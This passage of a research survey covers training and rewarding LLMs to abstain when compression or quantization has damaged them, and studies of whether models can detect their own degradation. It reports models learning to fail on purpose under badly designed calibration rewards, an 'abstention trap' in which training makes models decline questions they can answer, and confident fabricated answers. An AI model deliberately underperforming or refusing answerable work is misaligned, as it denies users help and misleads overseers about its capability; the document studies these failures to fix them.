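Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smaller Claude model, held back more often than Sonnet and gave fewer false answers. But when it answered without a hedge, its stated confidence was much less reliable than Sonnet's as an indicator of whether it was right. An operator could reasonably trust Haiku to abstain without relying on the percentages it states. GPT-5.4-mini was slightly better calibrated than Haiku but held back far less often. The models ran without extended reasoning, and the automatic labels somewhat exaggerated the differences compared with human judgments.

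A model with high accuracy may still answer questions when it should abstain. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test launched in October 2026, a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but scores 46, which implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54. Its results imply that it answers only about 59% correctly, but it abstains on most of the questions it can't answer and gets only about 5% wrong.

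An operator choosing a fallback model should compare how often each candidate is wrong when it answers, not just how much it knows. A small model trained to abstain may be a better choice than a heavily compressed copy of a large one, because the copy learned when to answer and when to abstain before compression removed some of its knowledge.

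## Training a model to decline only when it has lost the answer

A developer can also train a model on examples of the damage, so that it learns which questions it can still answer. In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, two researchers at the University of Southern California did this for KV-cache compression, which discards part of a model's working memory of the text it has read.

One test question was "Who founded the company that distributed the film UHF?" The answer, Mike Medavoy, depends on a few words in a long passage. If the compressor deletes the founder's name but keeps most of the rest, the text still reads fluently and seems to be on topic. Given such a text, the untrained model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered "Kevin Smith". It should have abstained, and should have answered only if the name had survived.

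### Building the training examples

The researchers ran a compressor called KVzip over each passage, set to keep between 5% and 80% of the tokens. This produced a survival mask, a list with a 1 for each token KVzip kept and a 0 for each token it deleted.

Next they located the evidence. The questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question takes two steps, such as finding the film's distributor and then the distributor's founder. MuSiQue supplies a short answer for each step, and the researchers found those exact words in the passage. The typical answer was three tokens long. For each of these spans, they calculated

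evidence survival = tokens kept in the span / tokens in the span

The question needs both steps, so the label depends on the span that survived least. If that span's survival is at least 0.8, the label is "confident" and the model should answer. If it is below 0.3, the label is "abstain". The researchers discarded examples in between. With a three-token span, the model should answer if all three tokens survive and abstain if none do, and the example is discarded if one or two survive.

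This only works with short spans. In a trial with whole paragraphs of about 100 tokens, a compressor set to keep half the text kept about half of every paragraph, so all 50 examples fell between the thresholds and none could be used for training.

Finally, they trained the model on about 2,600 examples to write either the answer or a fixed sentence saying that it could not determine the answer from the context. The loss, which training tries to minimize, has two parts:

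loss = −Σ log P(answer) − Σ log P(abstention sentence)

The first sum covers the "confident" examples and penalizes the model for abstaining when the evidence is there. The second covers the "abstain" examples and penalizes it for answering when the evidence is gone. With only the second sum, the model could minimize its loss by abstaining on everything.

The prompts contained the surviving text and the question, with no notice that anything was missing. The model therefore had to judge each case from the text. Training changed only an add-on equal to 0.13% of the network's size.

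### Trained caution and prompted caution

The test set had 463 examples, of which 366 had lost their evidence. On those 366, training cut the number of confident wrong answers from 232 to 7. Accuracy on the other 97 rose from 48% to 56%, so the model was not simply abstaining on everything. When the researchers repeated the process with Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 228 to 10.

Instead of training the model, they also tried instructing it to say that it could not determine the answer if the context lacked enough evidence, and otherwise to answer. When KVzip kept 80% of the text, the evidence survived for 69 of 73 questions, yet the instructed model abstained on 49% of those it could still answer. A version trained on deletions by three different compressors abstained on 10%. With the other compressors, the instructed model abstained on 49 to 51% of the answerable questions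 and the trained one on 6 to 10%.

A general instruction to be cautious made the model perform worse. It handled 34% of the 73 questions correctly with the instruction and 51% without it. An operator who responds to mild compression by telling the model to be careful could lose many of the answers that the compression left intact.

The advantage of training was less certain when the compressor kept half the text. Across four compressor settings, the trained model scored 7 percentage points higher than the instructed one, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17).

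To check whether the trained model was reacting to the content of the text or only to its length, the researchers took 22 answerable questions and made two texts of equal length for each, one from the half of the tokens that KVzip ranked highest and one from the lowest-ranked half. The model answered 14 of the 22 correctly from the highest-ranked tokens and abstained on all 22 with the lowest-ranked ones. In another test, they replaced only the answer-bearing tokens with random tokens from the same passage. Abstention rose from 16.5% to 56.7%, so the model was sensitive to the loss of those few words, but it still answered more than 40% of the questions.

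### A rule that ignores the text

A much simpler policy can beat the trained model on the full test. The table gives the share of examples on which each model either answered correctly when the evidence survived or abstained when it didn't.

| Text kept | Evidence survived | Evidence lost | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 100 | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 1 | 94 | 27% | 99% |
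| 20% | 2 | 80 | 30% | 92% |
| 30% | 3 | 62 | 35% | 79% |
| 50% | 22 | 26 | 44% | 66% |
| 80% | 69 | 4 | 51% | 60% |

If the software abstains whenever the compressor keeps less than 80% of the text and answers otherwise, it makes the right choice on 431 of the 463 examples (93%). The trained model scores 86%.

The comparison overstates the rule's performance because it counts the rule as correct for choosing to answer, even if the answer would be wrong. The untrained model got 36 of the 69 answerable questions right at 80% retention, so if it supplied the answers, the rule and the model together would score 86%, the same as the trained model. Still, the serving software has a record of how much text it kept, so it could apply this rule with very little extra computation.

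The rule does well because most of the test examples had lost so much text that declining was nearly always right. But it would also decline all 28 answerable questions at the lower settings. At 50%, where answerable and unanswerable questions were almost equally common, always answering or always declining could score no more than 54%, while the version trained on three compressors scored 69%.

The trained model also seems to rely partly on how much text is missing. When 80% of the text was kept, only four questions had lost their evidence, and the model fabricated answers to all four. The researchers concede that it learned "the easy version" of the task.

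Some of the labels were wrong too. GPT-5 reviewed 200 examples labelled "confident" and found that in 55 of them the remaining text did not support the answer. Typically, the text still contained the answer but not the words connecting it to the question. In the film example, Medavoy's name might remain in the text with nothing to link his company to *UHF*.

### Other compressors and a real compressed cache

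Training on KVzip's deletions raised the score by 53 percentage points on KVzip but only 21 on SnapKV, a compressor that keeps different tokens. On 89 examples, the model correctly abstained under KVzip but fabricated an answer under SnapKV. The version trained on three compressors abstained on 82 of these. Training on randomly deleted tokens worked about as well as training on three compressors in tests on KVzip. A developer may therefore not need to know exactly which tokens a host will discard.

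All the results above come from a simulation in which the model read the surviving tokens as a new prompt. In real use, the model reads the full text first, and the compressor then deletes entries from its cache. *Compression-Aware Abstention* reports much worse results in that setting. At 80% retention, the untrained model answered only one of the 69 answerable questions correctly. A version trained directly on compressed caches got 22 right and 21 wrong and abstained on the other 26. Its over-abstention rate was 38%, compared with 6 to 10% in the simulation. Its overall score was 31.5%, while the best simulated score was 65.8%.

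*Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) explains why some losses cannot be repaired. If compression removes every cache entry through which the model could reach the evidence, and no surviving entry holds a copy, the model can use only what it learned in training. No instruction can recover the lost words, so the best the model can do is abstain or read the source again.

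### When an instruction is enough

Telling a model to abstain doesn't always make it abstain too often. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) told Qwen3 models to answer if a question was answerable from the given information and otherwise to abstain. With this instruction, Qwen3 4B abstained on 75% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%, and on only 0.6% of answerable ones.

The wording was similar to that of the instruction that failed on compressed text, so the difference in results is probably due to the task and the model. Li and Gu used short, intact questions, many of them maths problems with a missing fact, and their models reasoned at length before answering. A missing fact in a short problem may be easier to notice than a few missing words in a long, damaged passage.

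Li and Gu then trained the model to behave the same way without the instruction as it had with it. They used ten training updates on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose to 86%, but wrongful abstention rose to 3.2% and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on the same problem with the rate included did not help, so the problem had to be unanswerable.

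### Reasoning training can reduce abstention

Li and Gu's models often answered even after stating in their reasoning that a fact was missing. Qwen3 4B invented an answer in more than 40% of such cases. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable problems without saying so in their answers.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to training models to reason. Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models those were built from. On questions they should have declined, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects their training had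 emphasized.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward is the cause, since this training mostly rewards definite, checkable answers. In another series of models, abstention fell after a training stage that rewarded only verifiably correct results. A detailed instruction increased abstention without much over-abstention, though the researchers doubt it fixes the underlying weakness.

Later studies found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six models and found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would decline impossible or ambiguous instructions to a robot, and found that higher reasoning settings lowered abstention throughout the GPT-5.4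 family. Merely asking a model to reason step by step has a smaller effect, lowering abstention accuracy by 2.6% on average in *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026).

This matters for a system whose thinking budget has been cut. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped one model's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With a lower limit, the model was less accurate on answerable questions but abstained on unanswerable ones at least as often. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so an operator would have to check the effect for each model.

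Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the reward to penalize reasoning that continues after the model has established whether any information is missing. In their tests, models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. The new reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

### Rewarding abstention

A more common approach is to score abstention directly. In *TruthRL* (2025), a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training software samples several replies to each question and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. If six replies are wrong and two are abstentions, the average is −0.75. The abstentions score above that, so the model learns to abstain more on similar questions.

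Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above average in those groups, so the model may stop answering before it has learned to answer correctly. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83% and answered 12% correctly, compared with 23% correct when it was given only an instruction.

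Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model can sometimes answer the question. Abstaining loses a point if any reply in the group sampled for that question is right, and earns a point if none is. Training begins with a stage that mostly rewards right answers. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
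|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL is the best of the four if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. If a wrong answer loses four times as many, the more cautious model trained with the fixed reward does better than KARL, losing about 11 points per 100 questions instead of 24, though always abstaining would beat both. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusted the reward for abstaining during training, and beat the fixed version on 17 of 31 datasets.

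Changing the size of a fixed reward for declining mostly trades one kind of failure for another. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found that raising the reward made search agents' answers more reliable, but the agents got far fewer questions right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had the best results with moderate rewards.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why a model may not recover from the trap of almost always abstaining. The reward's effect on whether the model answers is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that it answers. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but the same factor weakens the penalty's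 effect, so it also does little to make the model answer again.

The researchers confirmed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering a separate set of easy questions fell from about 1 to below 0.01. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94 to 97% of them right. The probability of answering also collapsed in a 7-billion-parameter model, and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

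The collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average, so a degraded model is especially vulnerable. If a wrong answer loses four points, a model that is right 90% of the time gains points by answering everything, but a compressed copy that is right 70% of the time loses them. A reward that was safe for the original could therefore teach the copy to abstain on questions it can still answer.

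### Training confidence and leaving the choice to software

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence *c*. Software then applies the threshold once the model is in use. The reward is

reward = α*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence, and α is the extra reward for being right.

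Without that extra reward, the model could gain by failing on purpose. If it has a 30% chance of being right and honestly reports a confidence of 0.3, it earns 0.79 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 1. With α set to 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate failure still earns 1. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do learn to fail on purpose under badly designed rewards of this kind.

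With this method, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose too. Che and colleagues read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so they have not shown that it can reliably state that confidence in words.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, question whether abstention needs special training. They compared *TruthRL*'s method with an external filter that withholds an answer when the model's repeated attempts differ in meaning. When both methods answered the same share of questions, about 84% of the questions each declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The trained model made fewer errors overall mainly because training had improved its answers. When they trained a model only for accuracy and added a filter based on its activations, its error rate was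 1.5 percentage points lower than *TruthRL*'s on average, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

Terven and colleagues also had more success with a separate selector than with reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, the best of their four training recipes scored 0.009 points per question, compared with 0.024 for a calibrated filter on the untrained model and 0.042 for the selector. The methods used different amounts of training, so the comparison was uneven.

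An operator can adjust a confidence filter's threshold or refit the filter without retraining the model, which is useful when the system's condition changes. But the filter has to detect answers that the model invented after losing the evidence. *Compression-Aware Abstention* does not compare its training method with a confidence filter, so a developer choosing between the two would need to test both on the same compressed caches.

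## Finding out whether a model can tell that it is degraded

Confidence filters and abstention training both deal with one question at a time. It would be simpler to ask the model whether it is degraded and apply stricter rules whenever it answers yes. This works only if the model can detect a change in itself that the prompt usually doesn't show.

### The comparison with anosognosia

Izawa and colleagues named their study of quantized models after anosognosia, a neurological condition in which people with brain damage fail to recognise their own impairment. A patient with a paralysed arm, for example, may insist that it works. Similarly, quantization, which rounds a model's weights, might reduce the model's abilities without changing its assessment of them.

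Some patients become aware of their impairment after watching a video of themselves, so in one experiment the researchers tested whether models do better after reading their own answers.

The comparison doesn't fit in every way. In people, the condition comes from damage to a monitoring system that used to work, whereas Izawa and colleagues think language models probably never developed one. The patient is also wrong about a lost ability, while the researchers asked models about a change to their weights. A person can know that their memory is failing without knowing which part of their brain is damaged. Some of the copies also had no measurable impairment to notice. Averaged over quantization methods, Qwen3 8B scored 0.2 points higher at 8 bits than at 16 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

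### Asking quantized models about themselves

Izawa and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using GPTQ, AWQ and rounding to the nearest value. They asked each copy whether anything inside it had changed, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

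The 8-bit copies gave much the same answers as the originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3 8B reported quantization more often, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantization methods.

The researchers think the shifts at 4 bits probably come from severe loss of performance, not awareness. Their benchmark scores don't fit that explanation well. Qwen3 8B lost only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro at 4 bits, the smallest average loss of the four models. One of the 4-bit copies of Qwen3 32B lost 43.3 of its 69.1 points, but that model's average answers about quantization barely changed. Losing more ability evidently didn't make a model more likely to report a loss.

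Showing the models their own work didn't make their reports more accurate overall, either. Each copy first answered an ordinary benchmark question, then was asked the same three questions with that answer in view.

*Do You Feel Dizzy?* found the same failure in a smaller model. The stock Qwen3 1.7B had to choose which of nine number formats it was running in, and it was right in 11.5% of 1,224 trials, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing. It named one of two high-precision formats whatever it was running in, so a user who asked a badly compressed copy would have received a reassuring but wrong answer.

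### Information the model has but doesn't report

A model might fail to report its precision because it contains no information about that precision, or because the information doesn't affect its answers. To find out which, Izawa and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a copy's precision from its activations.

They first had the 16-bit model read answers written by all three versions, and trained a probe on its activations. The probe did little better than chance, so the text held almost no sign of which version had written it. They then gave all three versions the same prompt and trained a probe on each version's own activations. After the first quantized layer, this second probe was almost always right. Its accuracy declined in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%.

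The researchers also trained the 16-bit models to judge the precision of the model that produced a text, or to pick, from two or three texts, the one produced at a given precision. Separately, they trained a small add-on, shared by the 16-, 8- and 4-bit copies, to report the precision of whichever copy it was attached to. The prompts were identical, so the right answer could only come from the copy's internal state.

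| Test | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on text from the three versions | 33% | just under 40% |
| Probe on a copy's own activations, early layers | 33% | nearly 100% |
| Trained model judging one text | 33% | 35–39% |
| Trained model choosing between two texts | 50% | 58–64% |
| Trained model choosing among three texts | 33% | 61–63% |
| Trained add-on, familiar quantization method | 33% | 100% |

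The trained models identified the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time when they had three texts to compare, but they kept confusing the 8-bit and 16-bit texts. When they had only one text, their accuracy was close to chance.

The add-on's perfect score did not carry over to other kinds of quantization, because it had learned to recognise particular patterns of rounding error rather than quantization in general. The researchers had trained it on GPTQ copies. When they attached it to 8-bit copies made by AWQ or simple rounding, it always reported 16 bits. Even changing the group size, the number of weights that share one rounding scale, sharply reduced its accuracy. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ didn't solve the problem.

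This could mislead an operator if a developer trains a model to report its precision and a host then compresses it with a different method. The model may report full precision, and the operator may trust the report because the model passed every test before release. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* instead builds a dedicated sensor into the model, because training alone could not teach it to distinguish the finest formats.

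Izawa and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters and none that could reason before answering, so larger reasoning models may do better.

### Disturbing a single sentence

Models are much better at detecting some other kinds of damage. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero disturbed the activations of eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, while the models processed a sentence. In some trials they used dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, and in others they added random noise. They did not change the words of the prompt.

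In the first test, each model saw two copies of a sentence and had to say which one the researchers had disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. To check whether the disturbance simply drew the models to that sentence, whatever the question, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked, for example, which was about animals. Over a range of strengths at which the models could locate a disturbance, they answered these questions correctly at least 95% of the time.

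In the second test, the models were given one sentence and asked whether the researchers had disturbed it. With no disturbance, the models wrongly answered yes up to 12.6% of the time. With the weakest disturbances, they answered yes at most 16.2% of the time. With the strongest disturbances, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise.

Olmo 3.1 32B was very good at locating a disturbance but rarely answered "yes", so its answers understated what it could detect. The researchers traced the shortage of "yes" answers to a late stage of training that made the model answer "no" more often whenever a question had no clear answer.

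### Why the two results are compatible

One plausible explanation is that a model can notice a disturbance when it has normal processing to compare it with. LawZero's first test included an undisturbed copy of the same sentence. The second test had no such copy, but the rest of the prompt was undisturbed. Quantization affects how the model processes every word, including the question about its condition, so the model has no normal processing to use as a reference. The trained models that judged text had a similar problem, since they could find a 4-bit answer among three but couldn't recognise one by itself.

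Neither study tested this interpretation, and Fornasiere and colleagues leave quantization to future work. Mild quantization may also do too little damage for a model to detect. Qwen3 32B could not locate dropout until the rate exceeded 18%, whereas 8-bit rounding changed a typical weight in Qwen3 1.7B by about 0.55%, though the two figures measure different things. This explanation is less convincing for the 4-bit copy that lost 43 points.

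Researchers could separate the two explanations by applying the same dropout to the whole prompt. If models then stopped detecting it, the lack of anything to compare against would more likely be the cause. In that case, a model might notice a brief hardware fault in the middle of a conversation more easily than compression that was there from the start.

However, models don't report every local disturbance. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered one internal component at a time in eight open models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. The answers were no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). Probes on two of the models detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and a version of one model that Ferrara trained for the task did it almost perfectly. LawZero's disturbances affected many layers at once, which may partly explain why its models did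 better.

One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5 7B, always gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question, but was less confident in it when Ferrara had altered its computation. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.647, so its confidence contained some information about the alteration that its answer did not.

### How a model detects an injected concept

Much of the research on how models detect disturbances involves injecting concepts into their activations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an "injected thought". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

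The same paper traces the process in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the later layers (patterns of activity inside the network) push the model to answer no by default. The researchers call these "gates". An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, each of which responds weakly to disturbances in a particular direction. Together, these earlier features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. When the researchers returned the strongest gates to their undisturbed levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

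This ability seems to come from preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. Before that stage, Olmo 3.1 32B gave many false alarms and couldn't tell injected trials from normal ones. But Fornasiere and colleagues found that Olmo could already locate dropout or noise after pretraining, an earlier stage.

A model's default answer can hide what it has detected. When the researchers removed Gemma's internal direction for refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. An operator shouldn't copy this, because the same direction helps the model refuse harmful requests. Changing the prompt can also have a large effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a Qwen 32B model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6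 points.

Nobody has shown that quantization triggers this process. An injected concept is a strong push in one direction, while rounding spreads small errors through the whole network.

### The objection that models only detect anomalies

A model that correctly reports a disturbance may only be reacting to something unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in the usual experiment, something is unusual in exactly the trials where someone altered the model's activations. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

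Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had passed the usual test, but they often classified these new trials as injections too. When they were then given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

Singh and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for a model that represents its own internal states as such. Better scores alone wouldn't prove that a model does this, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations exceed a set size could detect many injections without representing anything about itself.

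In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) agree that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, but still call this introspection. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they tested detected 54% of injections at the best layer and gave no false alarms in 30 normal trials. But when it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

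Their control questions also give reason for doubt. Under one strong injection setting, the model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't fully explain those reports. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), however, concludes that such a tendency can fully explain apparent success in yes-or-no tests. The tendency was weaker in LawZero's experiments, where disturbed models answered yes to questions such as "Is that sentence written in French?" at most 17.1% of the time when the correct answer was no.

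Asking a model which sentence changed avoids its bias toward answering yes, but the task may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed Olmo 3 32B's processing of one of nine sentences. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (about 11%). Even before training, when the weights were random, a probe was right 37.2% of the time. A model could learn to read such an obvious trace without being able to inspect the rest of its computation.

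An operator cares more about whether the model reports degradation at the right times than about whether this counts as introspection. A general anomaly detector would be useful if it responded to degradation, but the one in these models also responds to strange prompts. Izawa and colleagues' models also failed to report quantization reliably, even when asked only whether anything had changed.

### What a model's word is worth

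Suppose 5% of requests go to a degraded copy. If degraded and healthy copies are equally likely to say yes when asked whether they are degraded, a copy that says yes still has a 5% chance of being degraded. The evidence on 8-bit models is close to this case.

Now suppose the model could detect degradation about as well as many of LawZero's models detected strong dropout, answering yes for 66% of degraded requests and 12.6% of healthy ones. After a yes, the chance of degradation would be

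0.05 × 0.66 / (0.05 × 0.66 + 0.95 × 0.126) ≈ 0.22

Nearly four out of five alarms would still come from healthy copies. An alarm would give an operator reason to run a proper test, but not to switch models or start declining requests. If a copy answered no, the chance that it is degraded would fall from 5% to about 2%.

Today's models are less useful than that for detecting quantization. The operator should give almost no weight to a model's unaided statement that everything is normal, because models tend to deny problems by default and a different prompt can change the answer even when the model's condition hasn't changed.

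Even if a copy of a model can't report its own precision, its confidence in a particular answer can still be useful. The serving software is a better source for the precision.

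## Informing a model of its own condition

A model's unaided report of its precision is little better than a guess, so anyone who wants the model to account for its condition has to supply that information. The serving software can write it into the prompt, or a developer can build a sensor into the network.

### What the software can write into the prompt

Some of Anthropic's models already receive a running label of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's servers include the size of the context window (the most text the model can process at once) in every request to Claude Sonnet 5. After each tool call, they add a line with the number of tokens used and remaining. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, don't receive these lines. A developer can instead give them a task budget, which shows them a countdown covering their reasoning, tool calls, tool results and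 replies.

Developers could use the same method to tell a model its precision, how much of its cache the software has discarded, or which tools are missing. A label adds only a few tokens and requires no change to the network, but it is only as accurate as the record it is based on.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes how a countdown of an agent's remaining tokens can go wrong. Suppose an agent has used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget when the developer's software replaces the conversation's history with a summary. Anthropic's servers keep no record of the earlier use, so the countdown restarts from 128,000 unless the developer's software sends the true remainder, 83,000. The count can also be too low, because each new message from the user should bring a fresh budget, but the countdown currently still subtracts earlier exchanges that remain in the context.

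A precision label can also be wrong, because it records what someone configured and not what the processor computed. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* gives the example of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. On Apple's graphics processors, llama.cpp multiplies the numbers from a 32-bit file at half precision, so a label copied from the file would be wrong. A label also can't include a fault that nobody has detected, and a host that secretly substitutes a cheaper model is unlikely to label it honestly.

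### Building a sensor for precision

In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan of Stanford University wanted a model to detect its numerical precision from its own arithmetic. They modified Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B and ran each in nine number formats: one 32-bit and two 16-bit floating-point formats, and six integer formats from 8 bits down to 2. The floating-point formats are the hardest to tell apart because the weights are almost identical in all three, which differ mainly in the arithmetic.

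The sensor begins with an unused entry in the model's vocabulary, which the software inserts near the start of every conversation. When the model reads this token, it looks up a list of numbers that Dai and Fan chose so that each format would round them differently. Rounding to 4 bits doesn't change a number one-third of the way along the scale, because that scale has 15 steps and a third of 15 is a whole number. Rounding to 3 bits does change it, because that scale has only four steps. A number a quarter of the way along changes in the 4-bit format but not in the 3-bit one. With enough numbers like these, the pattern of changes identifies the format. Differences in how the processor adds up its products also alter the token's internal values, and the sensor relies mostly on these differences to distinguish the 32-bit format from one of the 16-bit ones.

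Switching from 32 to 16 bits changes the sensor token's early internal values by only about one part in 500, and the model may have to use this information thousands of tokens later. Dai and Fan therefore added an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and set its weights by hand. This head makes every later token attend almost entirely to the sensor token and writes a fixed code for the current format at each position.

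Finally, they added 256 neurons to each of the later layers and trained only these neurons to put the code into words, such as "Precision: q4_K". In half of the examples in the last stage of training, they gave the model the code of a format it wasn't running in and trained it to name that format. This forced the neurons to rely on the sensor. An earlier version trained without these mismatches was always right in a simulator but misnamed three of the nine formats in the real software. It had learned side effects of rounding, which the simulator didn't reproduce exactly.

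When the modified models had to choose among the nine formats, Qwen3 was right in 99.9% of 3,128 trials, up from 11.5% without the sensor. Llama was right in 98.9%. Neither model's score on a maths test changed significantly. The additions slowed the models by up to 10% and changed the first token of about a fifth of ordinary replies, usually harmlessly, such as from "Sure" to "Certainly".

### Checking that the answers come from the sensor

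To test whether the models were using the sensor, Dai and Fan removed its code while leaving every token of the prompt in place. Correct answers fell from 216 out of 216 to 71 for Qwen3 and 58 for Llama. The models still replied in the form "Precision: …" but usually named the wrong format, so a broken sensor produces a false report rather than a statement of uncertainty. When Dai and Fan substituted another format's code, the models named that format in 86 to 87% of trials, excluding the 2-bit format.

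They also rounded the sensor token in one format and the rest of the network in another. In seven such combinations, neither model named the sensor token's format in most of its answers, and retrained versions often gave different answers from the originals.

This conflict also arises in ordinary use, because many popular files mix formats. Q4_K_M, for instance, keeps some parts of the network at higher precision than the rest. One modified Qwen3 labelled a Q4_K_M copy 16-bit, while a second version, trained the same way, usually labelled it 4-bit. Both versions of Llama labelled it 6-bit. The models also mislabelled most formats they had not seen in training, because the sensor recognises particular patterns and does not measure how coarse the rounding is.

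The main results come from one type of processor. On three others, the models were right in only 44 to 78% of trials. Dai and Fan recalibrated one Qwen3 model for its original processor and for Nvidia's graphics chips, after which it was right 100% and 97% of the time, respectively. On a third type, for which they had not calibrated it, it was right 77% of the time.

The sensor failed even on the researchers' own example of a misleading label. On Apple's graphics processor, the modified Qwen3 always reported 32 bits for the 32-bit file, and Llama did so in 18 of 24 trials, although the software was multiplying at half precision. The sensor's code had changed with the arithmetic, but the trained neurons had not learned to interpret the new code. For now, an operator whose hardware or file differs from the researchers' should trust an accurate software record over this sensor.

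### Knowing the format without knowing the cost

Dai and Fan acknowledge a more basic limit. Their models can name their precision but can't report how much it lowers their performance, or when the sensor is unreliable. On the maths test, the unmodified Qwen3 fell about 8 points, from 64.8% at 32 bits to 56.6% at 4 bits, while Llama fell 2 points, from 45.8% to 43.8%. The format's name, which was the same for both models, is not enough to predict the size of the drop.

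A label written by software also leaves out how much the model's accuracy has dropped, unless someone adds measurements to it. A hospital's assistant that is told only "You are running at 4 bits" can't decide whether to answer a nurse. It would need a label such as "This copy gets 70% of questions about drug doses right, so pass them to the pharmacist." But an operator who has those measurements could instead have the software redirect the questions, without relying on the model to follow the instruction. A built-in sensor would be most valuable where the software's record is missing or wrong, and there the model would also need to know how much each format reduces its accuracy.

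### Models that expect to run out of room

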